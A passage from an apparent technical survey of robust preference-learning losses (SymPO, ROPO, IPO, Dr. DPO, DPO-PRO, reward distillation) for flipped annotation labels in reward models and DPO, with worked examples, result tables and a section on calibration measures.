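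That average is taken over all pairs. For an individual pair, the two rates are equal only if annotators see the responses in random order. Suppose A is always shown first, 60% of clean labels favour it, and labels favouring the first response flip 40% of the time while the others never flip. The pair's overall flip rate is only 24%, but 36% of recorded labels favour A, so a model trained with any of these losses would learn the wrong order. If the order were random, the flip rate would be 20% in both directions, and 56% of recorded labels would favour A.

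The theorem also requires both rates to be below one half. Nishimori and colleagues motivate it with an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's response to GPT-3.5's, whatever the quality. That annotator flips every label on pairs where GPT-4's response is worse, a rate of one, so the theorem doesn't cover this example.

The second part of the theory shows how ranking responses correctly improves the policy. The optimal policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by a factor that increases with the learned reward. If the learned order is right, this factor also increases with the true reward, so the two have a positive covariance under the starting model unless all responses are equally good. This covariance equals the policy's gain in average true reward over the starting model.

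The improvement can be tiny. For example, suppose three equally likely responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1. If the learned rewards match the true ones, the average true reward rises from 1 to 1.575. If the learned rewards are 0, 0.01 and 0.02, they still rank the responses correctly, but the average rises only to 1.007.

The theorem compares the policy with the starting model, so it doesn't imply that SymPO beats DPO. It assumes that training finds the exact minimum with unlimited data, that every pair has some chance of appearing, and that flips don't depend on the content of the pair. However, Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that annotators mislabel similar responses more often.

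This last assumption can be relaxed. If pair i flips at its own rate ηᵢ, the proof above still applies to each pair and gives it a weight of 1 − 2ηᵢ. Pairs with higher flip rates get less weight, but the correct order is still optimal if every rate is below one half and the network can represent that order.

### The MNIST test

Nishimori and colleagues tested the losses on explicit reward models for images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. The true reward was the digit itself, and labels followed the Bradley–Terry model. They flipped up to 40% of the labels on 10,000 training pairs, trained a small convolutional network for 100 epochs, and measured how often it gave the larger digit the higher reward on 1,000 test pairs. These are average accuracies over five runs, in percent:

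| Labels flipped | Logistic | Hinge | Unhinged | Ramp | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.8 | 89.4 | 77.7 | 92.2 | 91.2 |
| 10% | 80.8 | 81.2 | 76.9 | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| 20% | 73.9 | 74.5 | 74.0 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| 30% | 66.2 | 66.5 | 70.0 | 82.2 | 80.9 |
| 40% | 58.3 | 57.6 | 61.6 | 70.8 | 68.8 |

The ramp and sigmoid losses did far better than the logistic loss once labels were flipped, but they still dropped by more than 20 points when 40% of labels were flipped. The theory predicts that the order is preserved with unlimited data, but by the rough estimate above, 10,000 labels with 40% flipped carry only about as much information as 400 clean ones.

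Memorization is a more likely reason than the symmetry proof for the logistic loss doing so much worse. Over 100 epochs, a network has plenty of time to fit individual labels, and the logistic loss gives contradicted labels the largest weights. Stopping earlier might have narrowed the gap. The symmetry proof probably doesn't explain the gap because the test paired digits at random, and in that design the logistic loss would also learn the right order from enough labels.

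The unhinged loss reached only 77.7% accuracy without flips, probably because it keeps pushing rewards apart however large the gap already is. Its gradient raises the reward of any digit that wins more than half its comparisons and lowers the rest. The network's output was limited to between −20 and 20, so with enough training the digits 5 to 9 would all reach 20 and the digits 0 to 4 would all reach −20. That model would correctly order the 25 digit pairs with one digit from each group and get half of the other 20 right by chance, for an accuracy of 77.8%. A symmetric loss has the same minimizer with or without flips, but that minimizer can be a poor reward function.

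### Lost probabilities and fading gradients

Suppose a share q of the labels on a pair favours A, and let u be A's reward minus B's. The average sigmoid loss is

qσ(−u) + (1 − q)σ(u) = q − (2q − 1)σ(u).

For any q above one half, the expected loss keeps falling as u grows. *ROPO* proves that when the sigmoid loss is applied to DPO's implicit reward, the predicted probability at the optimum is 1 if the clean probability exceeds one half and 0 if it is below, so a 60–40 preference and a 99–1 preference get the same prediction.

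In practice, the margins depend on when training stops and on any limits on the network. If a pair's reward difference starts at 0, can move freely, and grows at a rate equal to its average weight, then with η = 0.2 it reaches these values:

| Clean probability p | Clean margin | Logistic loss, final | Sigmoid loss, 1,000 units of training | Sigmoid loss, 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 4.7 | 7.1 |
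| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 6.1 | 8.5 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 6.4 | 8.7 |

After 1,000 units, the model gives the 60–40 preference a probability of 0.99. Stronger preferences still have larger margins, but only because their margins grew faster. The ramp loss has a different version of this problem. It is constant for margins of 1 or more, so the scale of the margins reflects where the formula cuts off.

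The low weight on contradicted labels also slows learning from hard pairs with correct labels. At a margin of −5, a correct label has a weight of 0.99 under the logistic loss and 0.007 under the sigmoid loss. If the margin can move freely, the logistic loss takes 6 units of training to bring it back to zero, and the sigmoid loss takes 158. The ramp loss gives such a label no weight, so only training on other pairs can correct the error.

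DPO starts with every margin at zero, where the sigmoid weight is highest, so the problem arises only after training has moved a pair's margin in the wrong direction. This could happen if the model first learns a shortcut such as favouring longer answers. When a model gives a correct label a probability of only 0.2, the weight is 0.80 with the logistic loss and 0.16 with the sigmoid loss.

### How ROPO combines the two losses

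*ROPO* keeps a small part of the logistic loss. Writing k for the mixing parameter that the paper calls α, its loss is

[4k/(1 + k)²] · [log(1 + e^(−z)) + kσ(−z)].

The factor in front sets the largest possible weight to 1. The main experiments use k = 14, so the sigmoid part counts 14 times as much as the logistic part. As the margin becomes very negative, only the sigmoid part's weight vanishes, so a strongly contradicted label keeps about a quarter of the maximum weight. *ROPO* includes the logistic part because it leads to softer probabilities, which might help protect minority preferences, and because its larger weights on contradicted labels can be useful when the data are clean.

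The logistic part also gives the loss a finite minimum on any pair whose labels disagree. Setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives the equation

s = q + k(2q − 1)s(1 − s)

for the predicted probability s = σ(u). With k = 14 and η = 0.2, the ideal margins for clean probabilities of 0.60, 0.90 and 0.99 are 1.48, 3.32 and 3.76. These distinguish strong from weak preferences much better than the sigmoid loss does, but they aren't calibrated, since the 60–40 preference still gets a probability of 0.81.

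The full ROPO method alternates between training and removing the pairs with the largest losses. In one run on summaries with Llama-2-7B, 60% of the pairs in the highest-loss fifth of the data had flipped labels under ROPO, compared with about 34% under DPO. Both losses always decrease as the margin grows, so they would rank the pairs identically for any given model. The difference must come from training, which left flipped pairs with lower margins under ROPO. Policies trained with ROPO's or SymPO's loss also generally beat DPO policies in tests with many flipped labels.

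### Losses that ignore extreme contradictions

In robust statistics, a loss is called redescending if extreme outliers lose all influence under it. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, apply this idea to DPO. They calculate how far a small share of flipped labels moves the learned parameters, and call a method redescending if this effect approaches zero as the flipped label contradicts the model more strongly. They prove that DPO, cDPO, rDPO, IPO and another variant, Dr. DPO, are not redescending.

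Their alternative, Hölder-DPO, replaces the divergence behind DPO's loss with a more robust one. This multiplies a flipped label's influence by σ(z)^γ, where γ > 0 controls how quickly it fades. In practice, training minimizes

−(1 + γ)σ(z)^γ + γσ(z)^(1+γ),

which raises the margin with a weight of γ(1 + γ)σ(z)^γ σ(−z)². The default is γ = 2.

| Margin z | Logistic | Sigmoid | ROPO, k = 14 | Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 |
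|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| −2.20 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 2.20 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| 5.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Fujisawa and colleagues say that no existing alignment method is redescending, but their comparison leaves out the sigmoid loss and the forward correction. Under both, the weight of a preference label approaches zero as its contradiction of the reward model becomes extreme, so the claim seems too broad.

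At γ = 2, Hölder-DPO's training loss is symmetric. With s = σ(z), it equals −3s² + 2s³, and adding the same expression with 1 − s in place of s always gives −1. The proof for uniform flips therefore applies, and so do the drawbacks. The best margin is infinite on every pair with q above one half, and bringing a correctly labeled pair back from a margin of −5 takes about 1,900 units of training.

Fujisawa and colleagues also use the trained model to find flipped labels, since it assigns them low probabilities. They estimate the flip rate from the predictions and flag that share of the data, starting with the lowest probabilities. The estimate requires σ(z)^γ to be near zero for flipped labels under the true model. At γ = 2, this holds for a clear pair with p = 0.99, where the value is 0.0001, but not for a near tie with p = 0.6, where it is 0.16.

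They tested this on film reviews, using pairs with a clear difference in sentiment and flipping 40% of the labels. With γ = 2, the method estimated a flip rate of 0.24, and 93% of the labels it flagged were flipped, so it found about 55% of the flipped labels. With γ = 6, it estimated 0.41, and 83% of the labels it flagged were flipped, so it found about 86% of the flipped labels. The best γ depends on the true flip rate, so the method replaces one unknown setting with another, although the default worked reasonably well across their experiments.

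On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with no added flips, the estimated flip rate was about 25%. Chowdhury and colleagues chose 10% by tuning, and Pan and colleagues' software flagged 39%. Some of the 25% is probably honest disagreement. If training pushes every margin towards infinity, a pair on which people split 60 to 40 looks the same as a pair whose label is flipped 40% of the time. Fujisawa and colleagues found that many flagged pairs involved harmful requests where both responses gave the requested information, so neither was clearly better.

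Plain DPO trained without the flagged pairs produced a better policy than Hölder-DPO trained on the full data. This may be because the policy learns more from hard pairs under the logistic loss once most of the flipped pairs are gone.

A newer method, introduced in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026), reduces the weight of a label only when the model contradicts it. The method estimates a reliability between 0 and 1 for each comparison along with the policy. A reliability of 1 gives ordinary DPO, and 0 means the label is reversed. A penalty keeps the reliability at exactly 1 wherever the model agrees with the label. Luo et al. prove that, in a simplified linear model, the method identifies reversed labels on sufficiently clear pairs if training starts from a model that already points in the right direction.

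They also prove that recovering every flip from one label per pair requires margins of order log n, where n is the number of comparisons. A rough calculation shows why. On a pair with a large true margin m, a person honestly prefers the lower-reward response with probability about e^(−m). Among n such pairs, about n · e^(−m) honest labels look like flips, and this number is below one only when m exceeds log n. For 10,000 comparisons, m would have to exceed 9.2, which means an honest label would favor the higher-reward response with probability of about 0.9999. Few real preferences are likely to be that consistent.

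## Conservative objectives that limit the margin or plan for the worst case

Authors use "conservative" for two kinds of objective. One sets a finite target for the margin, so that no single label can push two rewards far apart. The other trains the reward model against the worst labels or rewards plausible given the data.

### IPO's fixed target

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proposes identity preference optimization (IPO) because DPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model can lose its effect. If every label on a pair favours A, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite reward difference, and the optimal policy never writes B, however large the penalty's weight β is. Labels are often unanimous by chance when a pair has only a few of them.

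IPO instead fits the margin z to a constant c with the squared loss (z − c)². The standard version sets c = 1/2 in units of DPO's implicit reward. At β = 0.1, training on a single label then stops when the odds of the preferred response against the other have grown by a factor of e⁵, or about 150, compared with 3.5 billion for cDPO with α = 0.1.

When a share q of the labels on a pair names A, the average loss is

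q(u − c)² + (1 − q)(−u − c)²,

where u is A's reward minus B's. The derivative is 2u − 2c(2q − 1), so the ideal margin is

u = c(2q − 1) = c(1 − 2η)(2p − 1).

Uniform flips therefore multiply every ideal margin by 1 − 2η. The logistic loss shrinks them unevenly, and label smoothing only partly corrects this. This table gives the share of the clean-label margin that remains when 20% of labels flip:

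| Clean probability p | Logistic loss | Smoothed loss, α = 0.1 | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

The result extends from single pairs to the whole reward function. IPO's average loss equals the squared distance between the margins and their targets, plus a constant. If flips multiply all the targets by 0.6 and the model can rescale its rewards freely, the best fit is also multiplied by 0.6, even when no reward function matches every target. Only the reward scale changes, so training with η = 0.2 gives the same policy as training on clean labels with β 1.67 times as large.

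The IPO loss expands to z² − 2cz + c², and only the middle term depends on which response the label favours. IPO is thus the unhinged loss from the previous section plus a penalty on large margins, z², which keeps training from pushing the rewards to their limits.

Flips preserve the order IPO would learn from clean labels, but that order can be wrong. In the earlier example with A, B, C and D, flips made the logistic loss mistakenly rank B above A. IPO makes the same mistake even with clean labels. It puts A 0.50 above D, B 0.42 above C, and C 0.45 above D, so B is 0.88 above D and outranks A. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that both responses in every pair are drawn independently from the same distribution. A response's IPO reward is then its average probability of beating a response drawn from that distribution, which preserves the Bradley–Terry order.

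### How IPO differs from label smoothing

Mitchell's cDPO also has a finite target, but the two losses differ in how hard they push the margin towards it. Setting c = 2.20 gives IPO the same target as smoothing with α = 0.1, and rescaling its loss gives it the same weight at the start of training:

| Margin z | Smoothed loss, α = 0.1 | IPO, c = 2.20, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| −5.00 | 0.89 | 1.31 |
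| −2.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5.00 | −0.09 | −0.51 |

IPO pulls an excessive margin back much harder than smoothing does, which helps when the model has memorized flipped labels. But its weight on a label that the model contradicts has no upper limit, so a flipped label on a pair that the model orders confidently has even more influence than under smoothing. A small c reduces this problem by keeping all margins small.

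The fixed target also has a side effect in DPO. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a policy can reach zero IPO loss on a pair and still give the worse response the higher probability. This can happen because IPO's target changes the starting model's odds by a fixed factor. At β = 0.1, if the starting model favours the worse response by more than 150 to 1, meeting the target doesn't reverse the order.

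### The worst plausible label

The second kind of conservatism comes from distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which defines a set of distributions close to the observed data and minimizes the highest average loss over that set. In the simplest version for preferences, each recorded label may be wrong with a probability of up to ρ. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, develop this for rankings of several responses. With two responses, their loss becomes

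(1 − ρ)ℓ(z) + ρ · max[ℓ(z), ℓ(−z)].

When the model agrees with the label, ℓ(−z) is larger than ℓ(z), so the worst-case loss is label smoothing with α = ρ. The target margin is therefore finite. *TPO* (2026), a robust variant of DPO, also derives a finite optimal margin, which shrinks as more label change is allowed.

When the model disagrees with a label, the worst case is that the label is correct. The loss is then the plain logistic loss, which gives the label its full weight. Planning for the worst case therefore limits the model's confidence without reducing the influence of labels it disagrees with.

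### DPO-PRO and soft labels

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) applies worst-case planning to soft labels. It argues that earlier robust versions of DPO make training needlessly cautious because they also guard against unlikely prompts and responses. Its method, DPO-PRO, takes the prompts and responses as given and starts from an estimate q of the preference probability for each pair. It allows the true probability to lie anywhere within √(ρq(1 − q)) of q, so a larger ρ makes training more cautious.

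The worst case is always the end of this range that contradicts the model. Because ℓ(−u) − ℓ(u) = u, the loss simplifies to

qℓ(u) + (1 − q)ℓ(−u) + k|u|, with k = √(ρq(1 − q)),

where k is smaller if the range would otherwise go below 0 or above 1. DPO-PRO thus adds a penalty on the size of the reward difference, and the penalty is strongest where the preference is uncertain. These are the ideal margins for the three values of ρ that Kim and colleagues tested:

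| Soft label q | No penalty | ρ = 0.008 | ρ = 0.03 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.74 | 1.05 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.14 |

At ρ = 0.1, every pair with q between 0.35 and 0.65 has an ideal margin of zero. Like label smoothing, the penalty shrinks margins further instead of undoing the shrinkage caused by flipped labels.

With a single binary label, q is 0 or 1, so k is zero and DPO-PRO is identical to plain DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing such labels first. With a smoothed target of 0.9 and ρ = 0.1, the effective target is 0.81 where the model agrees with the label and 0.99 where it disagrees.

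They trained Phi-3-mini, a small language model, on UltraFeedback with soft labels from a reward model, and simulated noise by mixing each label with its complement. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which a reward model scored the policy's response above the dataset's preferred response. Dr. DPO is described next.

| Method | No noise | 30% flips | 60% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
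| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3 | 27.7 | 23.2 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 |

Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO did best on this measure at all noise levels, but both other methods beat every version of it at 30% flips. When GPT-4o-mini judged the responses, DPO-PRO led only at 60% flips. Mixing at 60% reverses the preferred response on every pair, so a method can win at that level by learning less from the data.

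In a second experiment, Llama 3 8B wrote reward functions for deciding which mothers in an Indian health programme should get calls from health workers. GPT-4o-mini judged each training pair ten times to provide the soft labels. With 30% flips, the win rate was 63.9% for DPO-PRO and 45.0% for DPO. Without added noise, it was 35.3% for DPO-PRO and 55.0% for DPO. Nothing in the method explains why noise nearly doubled DPO-PRO's win rate, so these figures probably vary a lot between runs.

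### Dr. DPO gives less weight to high losses

Dr. DPO, short for "distributionally robustifying DPO", comes from Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*. They present it as optimization against the worst case, but the algebra shows the reverse. The loss is

−β′ log(average of e^(−ℓ(z)/β′)),

where β′ sets the caution. It multiplies each pair's usual weight by σ(z)^(1/β′), divided by the average of this quantity over the data. Pairs with high losses therefore count for less. The derivation searches the nearby distributions for the one with the highest average log-likelihood, which is the most favourable case for the model. A true worst case has the opposite sign inside the exponential and outside the logarithm, and multiplies the usual weight by σ(z)^(−1/β′).

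The difference is large on a pair that the model orders correctly with a reward difference of 2.20. These are the weights at β′ = 1, before dividing by the average:

| Loss | Wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| True worst case | 9.00 | 0.11 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Worst-case training over whole datasets is therefore a poor defence against flipped labels, because it concentrates on them. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) instead uses it to protect a policy when users' preferences differ from those in the training data.

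At the default β′ = 1, Dr. DPO's loss is −log of the average σ(z), so it has the same minimizer as the sigmoid loss. It therefore shares that loss's resistance to uniform flips and its infinite ideal margins. Its weight on a comparison also approaches zero when the model's margin strongly contradicts the label, which seems to conflict with Fujisawa and colleagues' claim that Dr. DPO is not redescending. For β′ above 1, the ideal margin is log(q/(1 − q)) multiplied by β′/(β′ − 1). With β′ = 2 and η = 0.2, this gives margins of 0.48, 2.09 and 2.70 for clean probabilities of 0.60, 0.90 and 0.99, compared with clean margins of 0.41, 2.20 and 4.60. A low β′, which Wu and colleagues call the conservative choice, is cautious about the data but makes the margins larger.

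They trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and measured how often the implicit reward agreed with the test labels. GPT-4 also compared the policy's responses with the preferred ones in the dataset. The results are in percent:

| Method | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 40% flips | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
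| cDPO | 63.5 | 55.3 | 51.5 | 45.7 |
| rDPO | 64.4 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 61.7 |

Dr. DPO had the highest accuracy at every flip rate tested. The win rates are less convincing, because Dr. DPO's rose by five points when 40% of the training labels were wrong. With Llama-2-13B, Dr. DPO won 63.7% of comparisons and DPO won 59.1%. Kim and colleagues may have tested a different method in their comparison, because the Dr. DPO loss in their appendix has the sign of a true worst case.

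### Pessimism over several reward models

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) models uncertainty in the rewards instead of the labels. It starts from the same weakness of DPO as IPO does and shows that the consequences can be worse than a margin that grows without limit. If no response appears in more than one pair and the policy can set each response's probability freely, some policies that minimize DPO's loss put nearly all probability on responses outside the training data, so even the preferred responses become very unlikely. The penalty β slows this but doesn't change where training ends.

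Their remedy is to train an explicit reward model, compute its reward difference for each pair, and distill these differences into the policy. The policy learns to match each difference with its implicit reward, using squared error. The target is finite and varies with the explicit reward, whereas IPO uses the same target for every pair. With sufficiently diverse pairs, distillation produces the policy that reinforcement learning on the explicit reward would ideally reach.

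The pessimistic version uses a family of reward models and maximizes the policy's improvement over the starting model, as measured by whichever reward model gives the smallest improvement. Suppose there are only two responses, A and B, and two reward models score A above B by 2.0 and 0.5. Training then uses the smaller difference, 0.5. If the differences are instead 2.0 and −1.0, any move away from the starting model lowers the expected reward under one of the reward models, so the policy stays where it is. Fisch and colleagues show that this objective is equivalent to adding a further penalty term to the distillation loss.

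The choice of the family of reward models determines how cautious the method is, and the method assumes that at least one member reasonably approximates the true preferences. Fisch and colleagues found that distillation performed about as well as earlier direct methods on unbiased preference data. On biased data it did significantly better than DPO and IPO, especially in its pessimistic version. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adds a related form of pessimism to DPO and IPO, but assumes the uncertainty about each preference is already known.

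### Wrong labels and surprising ones

Critics object that cautious losses can't distinguish a wrong label from a correct but surprising one. This is true of any loss that depends only on the margin. If the model gives a label a probability of 0.2, the label gets the same weight whether it is right or wrong. That weight is 1.6 times its value at the start of training under plain DPO, 3.8 times under IPO with c = 1/2, and 0.64 times under Dr. DPO with β′ = 1, ignoring the average that normalizes Dr. DPO's weights. Compared with Dr. DPO, IPO therefore corrects the model faster if the label is right but does more damage if it is wrong.

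Wu and colleagues argue for Dr. DPO by treating a high loss as a sign that a label was flipped. In their example, a clean pair has a loss of 0.1 and a flipped pair has a loss of 1.0. With β′ = 0.1, their relative weights are about 2 and 0, so a correct but surprising label with a loss of 1.0 would also get almost no weight. At the default β′ = 1, the weights are 1.42 and 0.58, so such a label still counts. Wu and colleagues also argue that methods with an explicit flip rate may miss more complicated noise. They attribute Dr. DPO's advantage without added flips to errors already in the data. That advantage suggests that discounting high-loss labels helped on average, but they did not check whether the discounted labels were wrong.

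DPO-PRO addresses the objection by using outside information, a judge's preference probability q. Kim and colleagues want the model to be confident only where the preference signal is clear. If q = 0.99, the label keeps its full effect even if the model gives it a low probability. If q = 0.6, the pair is ambiguous, and at ρ = 0.1 its ideal margin is zero. This doesn't help when the judge is confidently wrong.

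Distillation relies on the other pairs to counteract a wrong label. A label affects the policy only through what the reward models learn from it, so an isolated flip does little harm unless they memorize it. For the same reason, an isolated correct label that contradicts the general pattern also has little effect. When the errors are systematic, such as a preference for longer answers, using a family of reward models helps only if at least one of them lacks the bias.

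### Tests on explicit reward models

The results above for IPO, DPO-PRO and Dr. DPO concern DPO-style training. Their losses depend only on the margin, so developers could apply them to an explicit reward model without changing the algebra. Fisch and colleagues train explicit reward models, but they apply the conservative step afterwards, when they train the policy.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) is the closest test of worst-case training on explicit rewards. According to Kim and colleagues, it covers both DPO and the usual two-stage pipeline. However, it guards against changes in the distribution of prompts, and changing how common each prompt is does not correct flipped labels.

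Explicit reward models may also have less to gain from a finite target. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that regularization usually leaves these models underfitted, so their rewards stay finite even when every label on a pair agrees, which keeps the policy closer to the starting model. Whether this holds depends on how the reward model is trained. Afsharrad and colleagues' explicit model ranked some pairs in the wrong order with reward differences of up to 20, and a fixed target would have penalized differences that large.

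## Whether the methods improve calibration

Among pairs where a calibrated reward model gives one response a 0.8 probability of winning, that response wins about 80% of the time. Calibration applies only to pairs because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, the reward of a single response has no meaning as a probability.

### Three measures

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into bins, takes the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of pairs. Suppose a model makes predictions on 1,000 held-out pairs, and we count how often the label agrees with the response it favours:

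| Average prediction | Pairs | Labels that agree | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 500 | 280 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 160 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.08. A perfectly calibrated model would still score about 0.02 on this many pairs, because chance alone creates small gaps.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the label agrees and 0 if it doesn't. Held-out cross-entropy is the plain logistic loss on pairs that the model didn't train on. In this example, the Brier score is 0.227 and the held-out cross-entropy is 0.664. Replacing each prediction with the observed frequency in its bin would lower them to 0.218 and 0.626.

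A model can have an ECE of zero without distinguishing clear pairs from close ones. The labels agree with this model on 65% of pairs, so if it always predicted 0.65 for the response it scores higher, its ECE would be zero. Its cross-entropy would be 0.647, worse than the 0.626 of a calibrated model that separates clear pairs from close ones. The Brier score and cross-entropy depend on both calibration and this separation, so either can improve without better calibration. For comparison, a model that predicts 0.5 for every pair has a Brier score of 0.25 and a cross-entropy of 0.693.

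Preference datasets often list the preferred response in a fixed position, which can distort the ECE. If we score only the probability of the preferred response, every outcome is 1, and the ECE is one minus the average prediction. A model that correctly predicts 0.74 would then seem to be off by 0.26. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, avoids this by scoring every pair in both orders with opposite labels. Counting agreement with the favoured response, as in the example above, gives the same ECE if the bins are symmetric around one half. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) trained Bradley–Terry models on control tasks where the preferred item always came second, so its calibration plots cover only half of the probability range.

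### Which probability the model should match

With noisy labels, a model can't be calibrated to both the recorded labels and clean preferences. In the running example, the probability is q = 0.74 for recorded labels and p = 0.9 for clean preferences. A model that predicts 0.90 has an expected cross-entropy of 0.677 on recorded labels and 0.325 on clean ones, compared with 0.573 and 0.406 for a model that predicts 0.74. Which model looks better therefore depends on the labels used in the test, and a correction that worked will look worse on noisy labels.

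The following table gives the prediction of each loss in the ideal case, with unlimited labels on each pair and η = 0.2:

| Loss | p = 0.60 | p = 0.90 | p = 0.99 | Calibrated to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.79 | Recorded labels |
| Smoothed, α = 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.68 | Neither |
| Either correction, ε = 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.99 | Clean preferences |
| Either correction, ε = 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.87 | Neither |
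| *ROPO*, k = 14 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.98 | Neither |
| Sigmoid | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 | Neither |

In theory, a reward model should be trained with the plain loss to predict what annotators will mark, and with a loss correction that uses the correct flip rate to predict what people prefer. Label smoothing moves the model's predictions away from both.

Several of these predictions are easy to convert after training. Subtracting α from a smoothed model's prediction and dividing by 1 − 2α recovers q, and the same step with η instead of α turns the plain model's 0.74 into 0.90. Someone who knows the flip rate can therefore correct a plainly trained model's predictions without changing its loss, at least one pair at a time. IPO's margins aren't log-odds, but the ideal margin is u = c(2q − 1), so q = 1/2 + u/(2c). No formula recovers q from the sigmoid loss's ideal margins, because they are all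 infinite.

### When two errors cancel

Real networks are trained on few labels per pair, so they overfit, and their predictions on new pairs tend to be too extreme. Label smoothing can then improve calibration, even though it makes the ideal prediction worse. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) describes smoothing as a regularizer that makes a model less confident on all examples. This helps a model that is overconfident everywhere, whether or not any labels are wrong.

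Smoothing can raise or lower the ECE, depending on how badly the plain model overfits. For example, an overfitted plain model might predict 0.95 on a group of new pairs where the recorded labels agree 74% of the time, a gap of 0.21. Training with smoothing at α = 0.2 stops raising the margin on a memorized pair once the model's predicted probability reaches 0.80. If its predictions on the new pairs also stop at 0.80, the gap falls to 0.06. With unlimited labels on each pair, however, the plain model would correctly predict 0.74, and the same smoothing would lower the prediction to 0.64, creating a gap of 0.10.

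The label flips that Shen and colleagues added to UltraFeedback probably also improved calibration by making overconfident predictions less extreme.

### Temperature scaling as a control

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues popularized in 2017, is a much simpler way to remove general overconfidence. It leaves training unchanged and divides the finished model's rewards by one constant T, so the predicted probability becomes σ(z/T). We choose T on held-out pairs, usually by minimizing cross-entropy. A T above 1 moves every prediction towards one half. In the example above, a margin of 2.94 (a probability of 0.95) should be 1.05 (a probability of 0.74), so T is 2.8.

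The temperature T needed to calibrate a real model can be large. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) fitted T for the language model Gemma 3 12B on 40,000 two-choice questions about latitude and got 3.3. At that temperature, a stated confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.71.

Temperature scaling changes only the reward scale, so accuracy and the best-of-n choice stay the same. This makes it a good control for label smoothing and loss correction. If a smoothed or corrected model is better calibrated than a plain model, but no better than that plain model after temperature scaling, the new loss only changed the reward scale.

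The algebra suggests that label smoothing would often fail this test. At η = 0.2 and α = 0.2, restoring the ideal unsmoothed margins requires multiplying the smoothed margins by 1.67, 1.76 and 1.83 for clean probabilities of 0.60, 0.90 and 0.99. These factors are so similar that a single constant would undo nearly all of the smoothing. Loss correction is harder to reproduce with a single constant, because recovering the clean margins from the unsmoothed ones takes factors of 1.68, 2.10 and 3.41. Any one constant would leave the margins too small for clear pairs or too large for near ties.

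A fair comparison requires fitting a separate temperature T for each model, not just the plain one. If the labels used for fitting contain flips at the usual rate, temperature scaling moves predictions toward q. Getting predictions close to p requires either fitting T on clean held-out pairs or choosing it by minimizing the forward loss at the known flip rate.

### Majority labels against vote shares

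Fang and colleagues compared explicit Bradley–Terry models trained on majority labels with models trained on vote shares. They used Llama 3 models with one, three and eight billion parameters and four datasets with several votes per pair. The votes in MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 come from people, while those in PersonalLLM come from ten existing reward models. A tie counted as half a vote for each side, and evenly split pairs were left out. The tests were RewardBench and PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. The table gives Brier scores for eight of the combinations, and lower is better:

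| Training data and model size | RewardBench, majority labels | RewardBench, vote shares | PPE-P, majority labels | PPE-P, vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 0.310 | 0.264 | 0.288 | 0.248 |
| MultiPref, 3B | 0.194 | 0.209 | 0.295 | 0.236 |
| MultiPref, 8B | 0.244 | 0.203 | 0.275 | 0.234 |
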